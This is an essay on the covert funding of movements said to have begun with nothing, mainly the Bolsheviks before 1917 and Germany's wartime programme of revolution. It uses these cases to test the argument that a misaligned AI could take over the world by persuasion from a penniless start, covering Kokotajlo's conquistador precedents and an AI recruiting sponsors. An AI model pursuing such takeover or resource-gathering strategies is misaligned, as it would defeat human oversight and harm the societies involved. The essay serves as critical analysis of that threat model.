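# Hidden money and foreign sponsors behind movements said to have started with nothing

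## What it means for a movement to start without resources

The movements led by Lenin in Russia, Mussolini in Italy, Hitler in Germany and Mao in China all had income. Some of it came from foreign governments or wealthy backers, and some of those backers hid their support. Writers on revolution often cite these movements as examples of small groups taking over a state by persuasion and organisation alone, since each leader founded or joined a small group with little money and ended up governing a country. Historians have studied the funding for decades and still dispute how much arrived, when, and whether it changed the outcome.

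The Bolsheviks began in 1903 as Vladimir Lenin's faction of the Russian Marxist party, and in November 1917 they overthrew the Provisional Government in Petrograd, then the capital. Benito Mussolini, a former socialist editor, founded the Fascist movement in Milan in March 1919. The king of Italy made him prime minister in October 1922, while his followers were marching on Rome, and by 1925 he was a dictator. The Nazi Party started in Munich in January 1919 as the German Workers' Party. Adolf Hitler joined that September, became its leader in 1921 and became chancellor of Germany in January 1933. The Chinese Communist Party held its founding congress in July 1921, with Mao Zedong among about a dozen delegates, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic in October 1949 after a long civil war. The Fascists took three and a half years to reach power, the Bolsheviks and the Nazis about fourteen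 each, and the Chinese Communists twenty-eight. In that time a party can change its size, methods and funders several times, so we may learn little about how it won from how it started.

### The argument from history about AI

The claim that a movement started with nothing matters to people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An obvious objection to their worry is that such a system would begin as software in a data centre, with no army or bank account. One reply is that some humans also began with very little. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the essayist Scott Alexander wrote that Hitler used his oratory and his understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent, and treated him as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. Alexander also cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous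 inventor of Bitcoin, who he said had no resources except the ability to post on an internet forum. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds Lenin and Bonaparte as examples. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the point about persuasion without citing history, saying in remarks that MIT Sloan published that whoever can manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington without ever going there".

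The worked statement of the argument uses older cases. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, took three conquerors from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had brought down an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European troops, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if

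- it holds a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power,
- its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better than its enemies', but not by much,
- it knows very little about the world it is entering, and
- its own members are fighting each other.

From this he inferred that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people tend to think.

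In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, Kokotajlo argued that takeover is mostly a diplomatic process. The conqueror wins one fight, gains allies by it, and uses them to win larger ones. He was arguing against a simple model in which an AI appears in a laboratory with "very small amounts of money" and must therefore acquire technology god-like enough to outmatch the rest of the world combined. The figures in his post support his view for Mexico. At the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, so Spaniards were roughly 1 per cent of the army.

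Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, repeated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and also stressed that locals did most of the fighting. He thought human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could plausibly do much of the work of an AI takeover too. But he was reluctant to agree when the host suggested that an AI could break a country's morale with floods of propaganda. He said that people resist persuasion a good deal and that propaganda is one tool among several.

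Kokotajlo opened his post by saying that he was not a historian, that he had not looked into the cases in detail, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, though it is suggestive. After critics objected that epidemics had wrecked the American empires, he added the qualification "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later read three long history books on the subject, withdrew the qualification, and said that his original claims were correct. His Portuguese case does not depend on epidemics. He also considered whether he had cherry-picked and decided he had not, because three such conquerors from one small region in one short period could hardly be coincidence and he saw few failed attempts. But when someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he added that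 Cortés and Pizarro had come close to the same end. Those parties deserve more weight than he gave them, because they ran out of resources and a list of famous conquests leaves them out.

### Penniless, unaided, outspent

Kokotajlo wrote that all three conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", and called them examples of non-state entities conquering states. This fairly describes the fighting in Mexico and Peru, but it leaves out how the expeditions got their ships, horses and legal right to sail.

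Pizarro's case is the best illustration. According to Popular Archaeology's *The Conquest of Peru*, he formed a company in Panama with two partners, Diego de Almagro and Hernando de Luque. The local governor, Pedrarias Dávila, heard of the plan and demanded to join as a silent partner, so as not to risk his post. He put in some money and supplied the official licence that every expedition needed, and the first ship left in September 1524. Pedrarias was a covert sponsor of Pizarro's company, meaning a state, firm or other actor that supports a venture while hiding that it does so. In 1528 Pizarro went to Spain to petition the emperor Charles V, who approved the conquest and, as the Mariners' Museum's *Francisco Pizarro* recounts, made him governor and captain general of the territory in July 1529, before he had conquered it. Pizarro sailed in January 1531 with 180 men and 37 horses. According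 to *El clero y la fiscalización imperial* (2014), a wide range of private investors also provided capital.

Cortés also had backers. Martínez Saldaña (2021) points to the merchants and commercial officials of Cuba who helped finance his expedition, and disputes the idea that he paid for it out of an "omnipotent" private fortune. The backers' support later led to quarrels and personal claims. Albuquerque was carrying out a plan he had helped the king of Portugal make, and Kokotajlo himself says Albuquerque had more reinforcements and support from home than the two Spaniards.

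None of this refutes Kokotajlo, because "without resources" can mean three things. A movement is *penniless* if it has no money when it is founded. It is *unaided* if outsiders never give it anything significant, so it funds itself through dues, sales, members' gifts, trade, taxes or robbery. It is *outspent* if its rivals have far more than it does, whatever the source of its own funds. Pizarro was vastly outspent, but he was not unaided. A party with a rich founder can be unaided without ever having been penniless. A party that starts with no money and later gets a foreign government to pay its printers was penniless but not unaided. Whether it is outspent depends on its rivals' funds, which people who tell these stories seldom check.

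Kokotajlo's conclusion requires only that the conquerors were outspent, which is true. But the objection he was answering concerns a penniless AI, and Alexander describes Nakamoto as both penniless and unaided. Pizarro had a licence, a governorship, investors and 180 armed men when he beat an opponent with vastly more. A reader who confuses being outspent with being penniless or unaided will wrongly take his victory as proof that somebody with nothing can win.

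A good reply to this is that winning over a sponsor itself takes persuasion, and Pizarro did persuade an emperor to make him a governor. His backing might be a product of the skill he is credited with, and an AI with the same skill could find backers of its own. That seems right, but it limits the precedent to persuaders in a world with willing sponsors. A sponsor must already exist, have something to spare, and have his own reasons for parting with it (Pedrarias wanted a share of the profits). People who wish to prevent a takeover can therefore watch the sponsors as well as the persuader.

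### When the help comes, and in what form

The same sum can be decisive or trivial depending on when it arrives. Suppose a hypothetical party has fifty members who each pay one crown a week. Printing its newspaper costs 110 crowns a week, so it loses 60 crowns a week and will soon have to close the paper. A gift of 3,000 crowns covers the loss for fifty weeks. If the party grows to a million members who pay the same dues, it takes in a million crowns a week, and 3,000 crowns is half an hour's income.

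Early money, the funds that reach a movement while it is small and has little else to keep it going, can therefore matter far more than its share of the lifetime total suggests. Outsiders who gave only 2 per cent of a party's money over twenty years may still have been important. The date of a payment can help a historian decide where to look for an effect, but early money was not necessarily essential. The fifty members might have found another donor or printed a smaller paper, and plenty of groups have taken a gift and collapsed anyway.

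Support in kind, meaning help other than cash, can be harder to replace than money. It includes transit across a border, weapons, training, territory, and protection from arrest. A movement can in principle replace one donor's cash with another's, but some help is available from only one source. Pizarro's company, for example, could presumably have raised Pedrarias's money elsewhere more easily than it could have replaced his licence, which only the governor could issue. The same holds for a movement whose leader is stuck abroad in wartime, or whose soldiers can get rifles from only one neighbouring army. Such help may cost the giver almost nothing and appear in no ledger, so a study that counts only money will tend to miss it.

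### Four things to show about a secret payment

Arguments about secret funding often go wrong because people treat proof of one step as proof of the whole chain. Four separate things need showing:

- **Allocation:** the sponsor set the money aside.
- **Transmission:** the sponsor sent it.
- **Receipt:** it reached the movement.
- **Effect:** it changed the outcome.

Suppose a foreign ministry's ledger records 500,000 crowns for propaganda in an enemy country. A bank's files show that the ministry then sent 300,000 crowns to a merchant in a neutral port, who had promised to pass the money to a revolutionary party. These records prove the allocation and the transfer to the merchant, but not that the party received any of the money. The merchant also traded on his own account and burned his books, and the party's treasurer recorded no foreign gift. That spring the party's newspaper went from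 20,000 copies a day to 60,000, but the party's membership tripled in the same months, and the new dues might have paid for the extra copies.

A historian can say that the party received between nothing and 300,000 crowns through this merchant. Writing that it "got 500,000 crowns from the ministry" reports an allocation as a receipt. It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing came because the treasurer recorded nothing, since a treasurer who takes secret money has good reason not to write it down. The rise in circulation does not settle the matter either. Showing that the money had an effect requires a reasoned estimate of what the party would have done without it, and that estimate will be the weakest part of the case even where receipt is certain. Motives also make the record less reliable, because officials who run secret programmes like to tell their superiors that the money is working,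 while recipients like to deny that they ever saw it.

A movement can receive no more through a given channel than a sponsor sent, and a sponsor can send no more than it allocated. The amount received does not limit the effect in the same way, because a small sum at the right moment can matter more than a large one later.

All this assumes that the documents are genuine, and they may not be. Luque's reputation as the chief financier of the Peruvian venture rests on a late copy of a contract dated 10 March 1526, and *El clero y la fiscalización imperial* notes that several authors have doubted its authenticity on solid evidence.

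### Comparing sums in wage-years

The payments in these cases were made in roubles, marks, lire, francs, pounds and Chinese dollars, over several decades that included periods of severe inflation. Exchange rates are a poor guide to what the money was worth to the people who received it. A rougher but more useful measure is the number of wage-years, which is the sum divided by what an ordinary worker earned in a year at that time and place.

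If a worker in the invented country earns 1,500 crowns a year, the 300,000 crowns sent to the merchant come to

300,000 ÷ 1,500 = 200 wage-years,

or enough to keep 200 people on ordinary wages for a year. Now suppose that another sponsor pays 900,000 florins to a party in a country where a worker earns 9,000 florins a year. The figure looks three times as large and comes to 100 wage-years, half as much. The 3,000 crowns that rescued the party of fifty were worth two.

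Wage-years work best for measuring what small political movements mostly buy, which is the time of organisers, printers, speakers and guards. They work badly for rifles or newsprint from abroad, because those prices do not follow local wages. A figure in wage-years must also be tied to a date. For Germany in 1923, even the month may not be precise enough, because prices rose so fast that a sum could lose most of its value between the day a donor promised it and the day a treasurer spent it.

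## How the Bolsheviks paid for themselves before 1917

The Bolsheviks worked illegally for most of the years between 1903 and 1917, and their leaders lived mainly abroad, so they had expenses that a legal party could reduce or avoid. In 1908 Lenin was editing the faction's newspaper *Proletarii* in Geneva and planning to smuggle bundles of it into Russia through Capri and the Black Sea ports. The party also needed false papers, safe houses, lawyers, weapons and congresses in foreign cities, and it had to feed full-time organisers who could not hold ordinary jobs while hiding from the police. Supporting the exiles was another expense. In September 1905 Leonid Krasin and Alexander Bogdanov, who ran the faction's work inside Russia, told Lenin that "we will soon be bankrupt" if they had to support him regularly, according to *The Other Bolsheviks*, a history of Lenin's rivals within the faction.

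John Biggart (2023), in *The Case of the Debt to Anna Ivanovna Umnova*, used party archives to show how the leadership planned its spending a few years later. In June 1909 Viktor Taratuta, who had been its cashier that spring, told a meeting in Paris to expect 125,000 roubles. After setting aside 25,000 for a congress he had 100,000 left for three years, and he proposed a ceiling of 3,000 a month. If a Russian factory worker earned about 250 roubles a year, which is a rough figure for the period and too low for skilled men in St Petersburg, the ceiling comes to

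3,000 × 12 ÷ 250 = 144 wage-years each year.

The leadership could therefore have paid 144 people ordinary wages if it had printed nothing. Local committees in Russia also had some money of their own. Biggart suggests that the 125,000 roubles for three years of work were all to come from a single inheritance.

Members' dues could not have covered such a budget. Biggart calls subscriptions an unreliable source of income in these years. Lenin's pleas of poverty in 1908 are weak evidence, because the Bolshevik treasury took in 45,000 roubles between June and September that year. When the International Socialist Bureau in Brussels pressed him to repay a loan from the American soap manufacturer Joseph Fels, he replied that the intellectuals had deserted the party and the remaining workers could not pay. The party was also late with its annual dues to the Bureau, 900 francs, or about 340 roubles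 (less than one and a half wage-years). Both debts belonged to the whole Russian Marxist party, including the rival Menshevik faction, and Lenin seems not to have used his own faction's money to pay them.

The large sums came from a few rich people and from robbery. *The Other Bolsheviks* supplies most of these figures, and a wage-year is again 250 roubles.

| Source | Date | Roubles | Wage-years |
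|---|---|---|---|
| Gift from the merchant E. D. Miagkov | 1905 | 50,000 | 200 |
| Raid on a bank near Tiflis | December 1905 | over 200,000 | over 800 |
| Robbery of a mail train near Ufa | 1906 | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| Savva Morozov's life insurance | 1906 | 60,000 | 240 |
| Tiflis robbery | June 1907 | 241,000 to 341,000 | 964 to 1,364 |
| Loan from Anna Umnova | December 1907 | 4,600 | 18 |
| Schmidt inheritance, as arbitrators awarded it | June 1908 | 172,966 | 692 |

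Adding these sums together would overstate what the Bolshevik leaders had to spend. The party's Central Committee shared the Ufa money with its regional organisations, for example, and much of the Tiflis money proved unusable.

### Rich sympathisers

During the revolution of 1905, the Russian Marxist party's spending rose tenfold within the year, thanks mostly to wealthy donors. Not all of them wanted a Bolshevik victory. Miagkov paid for a publishing house in Moscow on condition that half of its pamphlets came from the Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival party that looked to the peasants. The Bolsheviks' most useful fundraiser was the novelist Maxim Gorky. He recalled in 1926 that hundreds of thousands of roubles had passed through his hands for the party since 1901, including tens of thousands of his own. These figures come from his memory, not from account books, and some of the money went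 missing. Parvus, a socialist whose wartime trading firm later employed Bolsheviks, owed money to Gorky and the Bolsheviks, and in 1908 the German Social Democrats held a secret tribunal over the debt.

Savva Morozov, a textile magnate, killed himself in France in 1905 and left a 100,000-rouble life insurance policy to the actress Maria Andreeva, Gorky's partner. Morozov's mother sued for the money but failed to get most of it. Andreeva sent 60,000 roubles to Krasin, a former engineer at the Morozov company, rather than to Lenin. This was far more than Gorky collected on a fundraising tour of America that year.

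The Bolsheviks also came close to benefiting from foreign state money, but received almost nothing. During its war with Russia in 1904 and 1905, Japan secretly paid for arms for Russian revolutionaries through Konni Zilliacus, a Finnish socialist. He and a Japanese colonel, Motojiro Akashi, bought about 15,500 firearms and 2.5 million cartridges and loaded them on a steamship, the *John Grafton*. The cargo was not meant for the Bolsheviks, but Krasin planned to divert it to them. In September 1905 the ship ran aground off Finland and blew up. Zilliacus got another 500 rifles into Russia through Stockholm, and some of those apparently reached the Bolsheviks.

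### The Tiflis robbery

Revolutionaries in these years often robbed banks, post offices and transports to fund their parties, a practice they called expropriation. The Bolsheviks were not the most successful at it. In 1906 the Socialist Revolutionaries took nearly a million roubles from a bank in Moscow and a similar sum from one in St Petersburg. The Marxist party condemned expropriation at its Stockholm congress in April 1906, while Lenin was out of the room. It did so again in London in the spring of 1907, and also ordered its armed squads to disband. A few weeks after the London vote, a Bolshevik gang carried out the most famous expropriation.

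In Berlin that April, leading Bolsheviks had discussed the raid. Simon Ter-Petrosian, known as Kamo, led it. A man in the Tiflis banking mail office gave the plotters the secret timetable of cash deliveries, and later said he did so because he admired Joseph Stalin's romantic poetry. Krasin helped make the bombs, which the gang brought into the city inside a sofa. Kamo badly injured his eye when he accidentally set one off while fixing a fuse. Stalin's part is disputed. *The Other Bolsheviks* finds more speculation than evidence about his involvement, but documents from official archives connect him with planning such raids from about 1905.

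On the morning of 26 June 1907, two carriages with bank officials, soldiers and Cossacks entered the main square of Tiflis, now Tbilisi. Robbers threw bombs from several directions and opened fire. A wounded horse bolted with the carriage holding the money, until one of the gang stopped it with another bomb. Kamo, dressed as a cavalry captain, drove off with the sacks and told a policeman he met on the way that the money was safe. The authorities admitted to three deaths, but the archives of the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police, record about forty deaths and fifty injuries. The gang hid the cash in a mattress, which lay for a time on a couch in the city's observatory. Kamo then carried much of the money to Finland, where Lenin was living.

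The State Bank never established exactly how much it had lost. About 91,000 roubles were in small notes that anyone could spend. The rest was in 500-rouble notes, and the police had their serial numbers. The Bolsheviks forged new numbers on these, and in January 1908 their agents tried to change them in several European cities at once. The Okhrana knew of the plan from Yakov Zhitomirsky, a trusted party member in Berlin whom it had paid 250 marks a month since 1902. The Okhrana had sent the banks a list of numbers, and police arrested Bolsheviks in Munich, Geneva, Paris and Stockholm.

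Krasin later exchanged some of the notes. The Okhrana first estimated that he got 200,000 roubles for them, then lowered its estimate to about 40,000. If the lower figure is right, the Bolsheviks could spend about 131,000 roubles of the Tiflis money, or 524 wage-years, and between 46 and 62 per cent of what they stole was useless to them. Krasin kept the proceeds for his own circle. In February 1909, according to Biggart, he also took 48 of the remaining notes, with a face value of 24,000 roubles, from Zhitomirsky, the comrade who was storing them in Paris and who was also a police agent.

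### The Schmidt inheritance

Nikolai Schmidt, a young member of the Morozov family, owned a furniture factory in Moscow. In 1905 he let the Bolsheviks turn it into an arsenal, and the police arrested him after the army crushed the Moscow rising that December. He died in his cell in February 1907, by suicide or from police brutality. He had asked his lawyer, Nikolai Andrikanis, to see that his property went to the party, but he left no will saying so, and nobody could prove whether he meant the whole party or only the Bolsheviks. In May 1908 a Moscow court divided 257,966 roubles equally between his sisters, Elizabeth and Ekaterina.

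Elizabeth was willing to give up her whole share, but to collect it she needed a husband who was not wanted by the police, and her lover, Taratuta, was. Krasin wrote to Gorky that it would be "a real crime for the party" to lose the money for lack of a bridegroom. The first man he asked declined. He then suggested Alexander Ignatiev, a general's son who had smuggled weapons for the faction, and Lenin persuaded Ignatiev to agree. Ignatiev married Elizabeth in the Russian embassy church in Paris in October 1908. She collected her inheritance, gave it to the Bolsheviks and went back to Taratuta.

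Ekaterina was harder to deal with, because her marriage to Andrikanis was real and he was not a Bolshevik. Arbitrators in Paris awarded the faction 43,983 roubles of her share along with all 128,983 of Elizabeth's, and Taratuta used threats and legal action to get more. Biggart (2019), in *The Shmit Bequest*, argues that both sisters did their best to carry out their brother's wishes as they understood them, even when the Bolsheviks objected, though many accounts present them as naive accomplices in a swindle. He also points out that the bequest was only part of Schmidt's estate, which the Bolsheviks were reluctant to accept. His view deserves weight because he works from the legal and financial details, whereas much of the older story comes from a hostile pamphlet that the Menshevik leader Julius Martov published in 1911.

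The money almost certainly arrived. In February 1909 six Bolshevik leaders signed a receipt for 124,915 francs from Elizabeth, or about 47,000 roubles. When her next instalment came in November, only Lenin signed. By then, as Biggart shows, he was keeping the faction's funds in his own Paris bank account and releasing them to the cashier as he saw fit.

The Mensheviks were furious because they believed Schmidt had left his money to the whole party. In January 1910 the factions agreed to reunite, and the Bolsheviks promised to hand over their funds to three German socialists, Karl Kautsky, Franz Mehring and Clara Zetkin, who would act as trustees. Lenin kept about half, according to *The Other Bolsheviks*. The Menshevik Pavel Axelrod told Kautsky that Lenin was hiding at least 100,000 roubles, but he was repeating what others had told him, and Biggart does not settle the true amount.

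Both sides lobbied the trustees for the rest until all three resigned in the autumn of 1911. Lenin then threatened to sue Zetkin. In January 1912 he gathered twelve of his supporters and two Mensheviks in Prague, where they elected a new Central Committee and claimed to be the party, and so to own the money. He promised a French lawyer 5,000 francs for recovering it by August, but the lawyer failed.

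### What the methods cost

For a few years the Bolsheviks had more money than their nearest rivals, the Mensheviks. In January 1909 a delegate from the Bund, the Jewish socialist party, said the Bolsheviks were strong by comparison because they had "both money" and some people. The money kept *Proletarii* in print, but it did not win the faction a following. Party committees across Russia were losing members in these years, and by 1911 only about a hundred Bolsheviks remained in Tiflis, where the robbery had made them even less popular.

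Control of the funds affected who led the Bolshevik faction. In August 1908 it passed from Krasin and Bogdanov to a new finance commission with no members from Bogdanov's circle, and the two men were soon in open conflict with Lenin over money as well as philosophy. The quarrel also affected Umnova, a sympathiser in St Petersburg who had borrowed against her own securities, at up to 8.5 per cent interest, to lend Krasin 4,600 roubles for two months. She waited until March 1910 for the last 3,500 and lost some of the interest. Biggart concludes that the Bolsheviks could have repaid her much earlier, and that the delay arose because neither side wanted to take over the debt.

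The police were well informed about all this. Their agent Zhitomirsky sat on the finance commission of 1908. Another agent, Roman Malinovsky, joined the Central Committee at Prague and won a seat in the Duma, the Russian parliament, later that year. The police paid him, but he was also one of Lenin's better organisers. *The Other Bolsheviks* credits him with much of the Bolsheviks' progress in the St Petersburg metalworkers' union.

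### August 1914 and February 1917

By the time war broke out in August 1914, the Bolsheviks had lost most of their old sources of money. Morozov and Schmidt were dead, and Gorky had complained to Lenin in 1912 that he had no money left. Kamo had robbed the Tiflis post office in September 1912 and gone straight back to prison. The government closed the Bolshevik daily *Pravda* in July 1914 and arrested the party's Duma deputies in November. Germans still held part of the Schmidt money, and the Okhrana reported in December 1915 that the factions were still fighting over it.

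The amount of cash Lenin had left is less certain. In 1912 he told Gorky that the party had a "healthy treasury", but he may have been boasting. In the autumn of 1916 he wrote from Zurich to Alexander Shlyapnikov, who was running the party's work in Russia, that he needed to earn something or he would starve. His letters of 1908 are a reason to treat such complaints with caution, though a leader with a large reserve would have had little need to look for paid writing.

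The Bolsheviks were therefore probably close to penniless when the tsar fell in February 1917 (March in the Western calendar), but they had already spent hundreds of thousands of roubles on newspapers, smuggling routes and people who knew how to run an illegal party. Some of that money had been wasted on feuds and failed plots, and many of the people were in prison, in Siberia or out of politics. Even so, the party had fourteen years of experience that the money had helped pay for, which a new group with equally little money would lack.

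## Germany's wartime programme of revolution in enemy states

While the Bolsheviks were running out of money, the German government was paying people to start revolts inside the British, French and Russian empires. Historians call this policy the revolution programme (*Revolutionierungspolitik*). It began within days of war breaking out in August 1914.

Germany was fighting France and Britain in the west and Russia in the east, and a British blockade was cutting off its imports. Its enemies ruled hundreds of millions of people who might want to be free of their rule, and a rising in India or the Caucasus would force an enemy to move troops away from the German fronts. On 30 July 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II was already demanding that the Muslim world rise against Britain. He and his ministers did not want a socialist Europe. Officials described the revolts as a means of fighting and tried to avoid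 making promises about the rebels' future after the war.

Prussia had done something similar in 1866, when Bismarck paid Hungarian exiles to form a legion for his war against Austria. Bismarck first checked whom the exiles represented and whether they would spend the money properly, but his successors improvised. In September 1914 the German consul in Bucharest reported that two agents would start a rising within ten days in Bessarabia, in the south-west of the Russian Empire. The agents received 50,000 marks and a promise of two million more in gold bars if they succeeded. Arthur Zimmermann, then under-secretary at the Foreign Ministry, agreed by telegram, but no rising followed.

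### Holy war

The Ottoman Empire entered the war on Germany's side, and on 14 November 1914 its religious authorities proclaimed a jihad against Britain, France and Russia. Max von Oppenheim, an archaeologist and former diplomat, had urged this for years. He set up the Intelligence Bureau for the East, a Berlin office that printed leaflets for Muslim countries and tried to win over Muslim prisoners of war.

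No general rising followed, and most Muslim soldiers in the Allied armies kept fighting. The Senussi, a religious order in Libya, invaded western Egypt in November 1915 with Ottoman and German help, but the British drove them back within months. In June 1916 Sharif Hussein of Mecca, whose support would have mattered most, rebelled against the Ottomans instead, with British gold and rifles.

German officials often knew little about the people they were backing. A Foreign Ministry survey of August 1914 recorded that a son of Abd el-Kader, who had led Algerian resistance to France, would attack the French with 500 horsemen if Germany equipped him. The man was actually Abd el-Kader's grandson, and he had no following.

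The mission to Afghanistan was better planned. Oskar von Niedermayer, an army officer, and Werner Otto von Hentig, a diplomat, crossed the Persian desert and reached Kabul in the autumn of 1915 to persuade the emir, Habibullah, to invade British India. He kept them waiting for months, then agreed in January 1916 to a draft treaty that required Germany to send him 100,000 rifles, 300 guns and £10 million in gold first. Germany could not deliver them, as he surely knew, and he went on taking a subsidy from the British. The mission left in May.

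German agents did more damage in neutral Persia. They paid tribes in the south to harass the British, and early in 1915 tribesmen cut the oil pipeline to the coast, stopping the flow for several months. Russian and British troops then occupied much of the country.

### Rifles for Ireland and India

Roger Casement, a former British consul who had become an Irish nationalist, arrived in Berlin in the autumn of 1914. He hoped to raise a brigade from some 2,000 Irish prisoners of war, but only about 55 joined. In April 1916 a German ship disguised as a Norwegian steamer, the *Aud*, brought 20,000 captured Russian rifles to the coast of Kerry. Nobody met it, because the rebels had changed the date and the ship had no radio. The Royal Navy caught it, and the captain scuttled it with the rifles aboard. A German submarine landed Casement nearby, and police arrested him within hours. The British hanged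 him in August.

The Easter Rising went ahead in Dublin without the cargo of rifles and lasted six days. It was probably smaller than its planners had intended because the rifles never landed. It changed Irish politics, but largely because the British executed its leaders.

The Indian scheme went wrong in much the same way. Punjabi migrants on the west coast of America had founded the Ghadar ("mutiny") movement in 1913, and in 1914 a committee of Indian exiles formed in Berlin with Foreign Ministry money. Thousands of Ghadar supporters sailed home to start a rising planned for February 1915, but a police informer gave away the plan and the authorities arrested many of the leaders. German agents in the United States had meanwhile bought about 8,000 rifles and four million cartridges and loaded them on a schooner, the *Annie Larsen*. The schooner was to meet a tanker off Mexico but missed it,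 and American officials seized the arms in June. Counting the *John Grafton* in 1905, which Japan had paid for, three foreign shipments of rifles to revolutionaries had failed at sea or at the landing place, two of them German.

### The peoples of the Russian Empire

According to Waller's *Lenin och de tyska generalerna under första världskriget*, the Germans at first looked for discontented national minorities, such as the Finns, rather than concentrating on the Bolsheviks. At times they preferred a separate peace with the tsar.

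Germany had its best result in Finland. From 1915 it secretly trained about 1,900 Finnish volunteers, who became a battalion in the German army. This was support in kind, and it took three years to have an effect. Most of the men went home early in 1918 and became the trained core of the White army, which won the Finnish civil war that spring with the help of German troops. Lenin's government had armed the Whites' opponents, the Finnish Reds.

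The Ukrainians and Georgians achieved less. Austria-Hungary and then Germany paid the Union for the Liberation of Ukraine, a group of exiles founded in August 1914, which produced pamphlets and taught Ukrainian prisoners of war. Georgian exiles got a committee in Berlin and a small legion on the Turkish front. Neither group started a rising at home while the tsar ruled. Further east, the German military attaché in Peking set out with a party of horsemen early in 1915 to blow up part of the Trans-Siberian Railway, but a Mongol prince's men killed them.

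People behind the Russian lines had good reason to wait until an army was about to reach them, because an earlier revolt risked slaughter. Russia, which ran schemes of its own, had armed some Assyrian Christians on the Persian border, and its vice-consul there reported in 1915 that they had suffered precisely because they were armed.

### Parvus and the strike of January 1916

Parvus, the socialist who had failed to hand over Gorky's royalties, had since grown rich in Constantinople, partly by supplying the Ottoman army. On 7 January 1915 he told the German ambassador there that Germany and the Russian revolutionaries had the same interests, because neither could succeed completely without the other. The ambassador recommended him to Berlin.

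In March he gave the Foreign Ministry a 23-page memorandum on how to bring down the tsar. It had three parts:

- support for the national minorities who wanted autonomy or independence,
- money for the socialist parties, which were to organise a political mass strike, and
- propaganda inside Russia and a press campaign against the tsar abroad.

*Aleksandr Parvus* (Khavkin, 2008) prints part of a handwritten draft from a Moscow archive. The first item is money for the Bolsheviks, and Parvus wanted the Germans to contact the party's leaders in Switzerland. He also wanted links with sailors and with revolutionaries in the Black Sea ports, an expedition to blow up railway bridges in Siberia, and simple recipes for explosives.

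The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, asked the treasury on 7 March for two million marks for revolutionary propaganda in Russia, and the treasury agreed two days later. Parvus got one million at once, according to Khavkin, and moved it to Copenhagen, where he built a trading business. His political and commercial money soon became hard to tell apart.

The Bolshevik part of the plan failed almost immediately. Parvus visited Lenin in Switzerland in May 1915, and Lenin refused to work with him. That autumn an Estonian nationalist, Alexander Kesküla, gave the German minister in Bern what he said were Lenin's terms for peace, though he had nothing in writing from Lenin. Waller reports that two earlier writers, Alan Moorehead and Michael Futrell, agreed that Lenin received some German money through intermediaries for a newspaper. The sum must have been small if Lenin's 1916 complaint that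 he was nearly starving was even half true. His name does not appear in the published German documents between May 1916 and the fall of the tsar.

Parvus carried on with other exiles. In December 1915 he told the German minister in Copenhagen that it would take about 20 million roubles to organise the revolution fully, and that it could begin on 22 January 1916, the anniversary of the massacre of demonstrators in St Petersburg in 1905. The ministry gave him one million roubles. The Hoover Institution's *Overview of the Alexander Helphand receipt* (Helphand was his legal name) describes a photocopy of his receipt for German money to further revolution in Russia. If a Russian factory worker earned about 320 roubles in 1915, a rough figure, the grant comes to

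1,000,000 ÷ 320 = 3,125 wage-years,

or more than twice the value of everything the Bolsheviks stole at Tiflis.

Tens of thousands of workers in Petrograd struck on 22 January, but workers there had struck on the same anniversary in other years without German help. No revolution began, which Parvus explained by saying his people had put it off, and the ministry cut back its support for him. His receipt does not show how much of the money he sent on to Russia. The tsar fell thirteen months later, in a revolution that Parvus had not organised.

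### What Germany spent

The Western Allies captured the Foreign Ministry's files in 1945, and historians have used them since the 1950s. The best-known selection is Zeman's *Germany and the Revolution in Russia, 1915-1918*. The German historians Fritz Fischer and Winfried Baumgart worked through the ministry's papers in the 1960s, and the usual totals come from their research. By the end of January 1918 the ministry had allocated about 382 million marks to propaganda and special purposes around the world. Russia's share was about 40.6 million marks, or 11 per cent, of which the ministry had spent about 26.6 million.

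This is good evidence that the Russian programme was large and that the ministry paid out most of the money for it. But the 40.6 million covered all of Russia for more than three years, and its many recipients included nationalists, agents and publishers, so it was not the Bolsheviks' income. The 26.6 million is what the ministry paid out, not necessarily what the recipients received.

The totals can also be too low, because they leave out whatever Germany's allies spent and the help that the army and navy gave in kind, such as the training of the Finns and the voyage of the *Aud*. Waller warns that the surviving record of contacts with the Bolsheviks is bound to be incomplete, perhaps especially on sensitive points.

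Less reliable totals have circulated since the war. The Auckland Star's *Spreading "Kultur"* (October 1916) printed a cable saying that Germany had spent £10 million on the foreign press in two years. That is about 204 million marks at the pre-war exchange rate, which is not absurd compared with the later archival total, but the cable came through an Allied news service that had strong reason to exaggerate German intrigue. DW's *Germany's role in the Russian Revolution* (2017) put the Kaiser's spending against Russia at around half a billion euros in today's money, without giving a source.

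### One sponsor and many failures

By the end of 1916 Germany had tried to raise revolts through at least eleven routes: the jihad, Afghanistan, Persia, Ireland, India, Finland, Ukraine, Georgia, Bessarabia, Siberia and Parvus's strike. None had brought down an enemy government or taken an enemy out of the war. A few had tied down troops or interrupted supplies, and the Finnish battalion became useful later. The twelfth was Lenin's journey across Germany in April 1917 and the payments that went with it. The Bolsheviks took power that November.

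Writers who look only at Germany's support for the Bolsheviks, and not at its other attempts to start revolutions, tend to conclude that Germany was a very powerful sponsor. Parvus's memorandum promised a strike that failed, and the party at the top of his list turned him down, yet DW called the memorandum "a roadmap for what actually happened" and wrote that the plan worked. If the Ghadar movement had taken Delhi and the Bolsheviks had stayed a small sect, writers would now be calling the Berlin committee's papers the roadmap.

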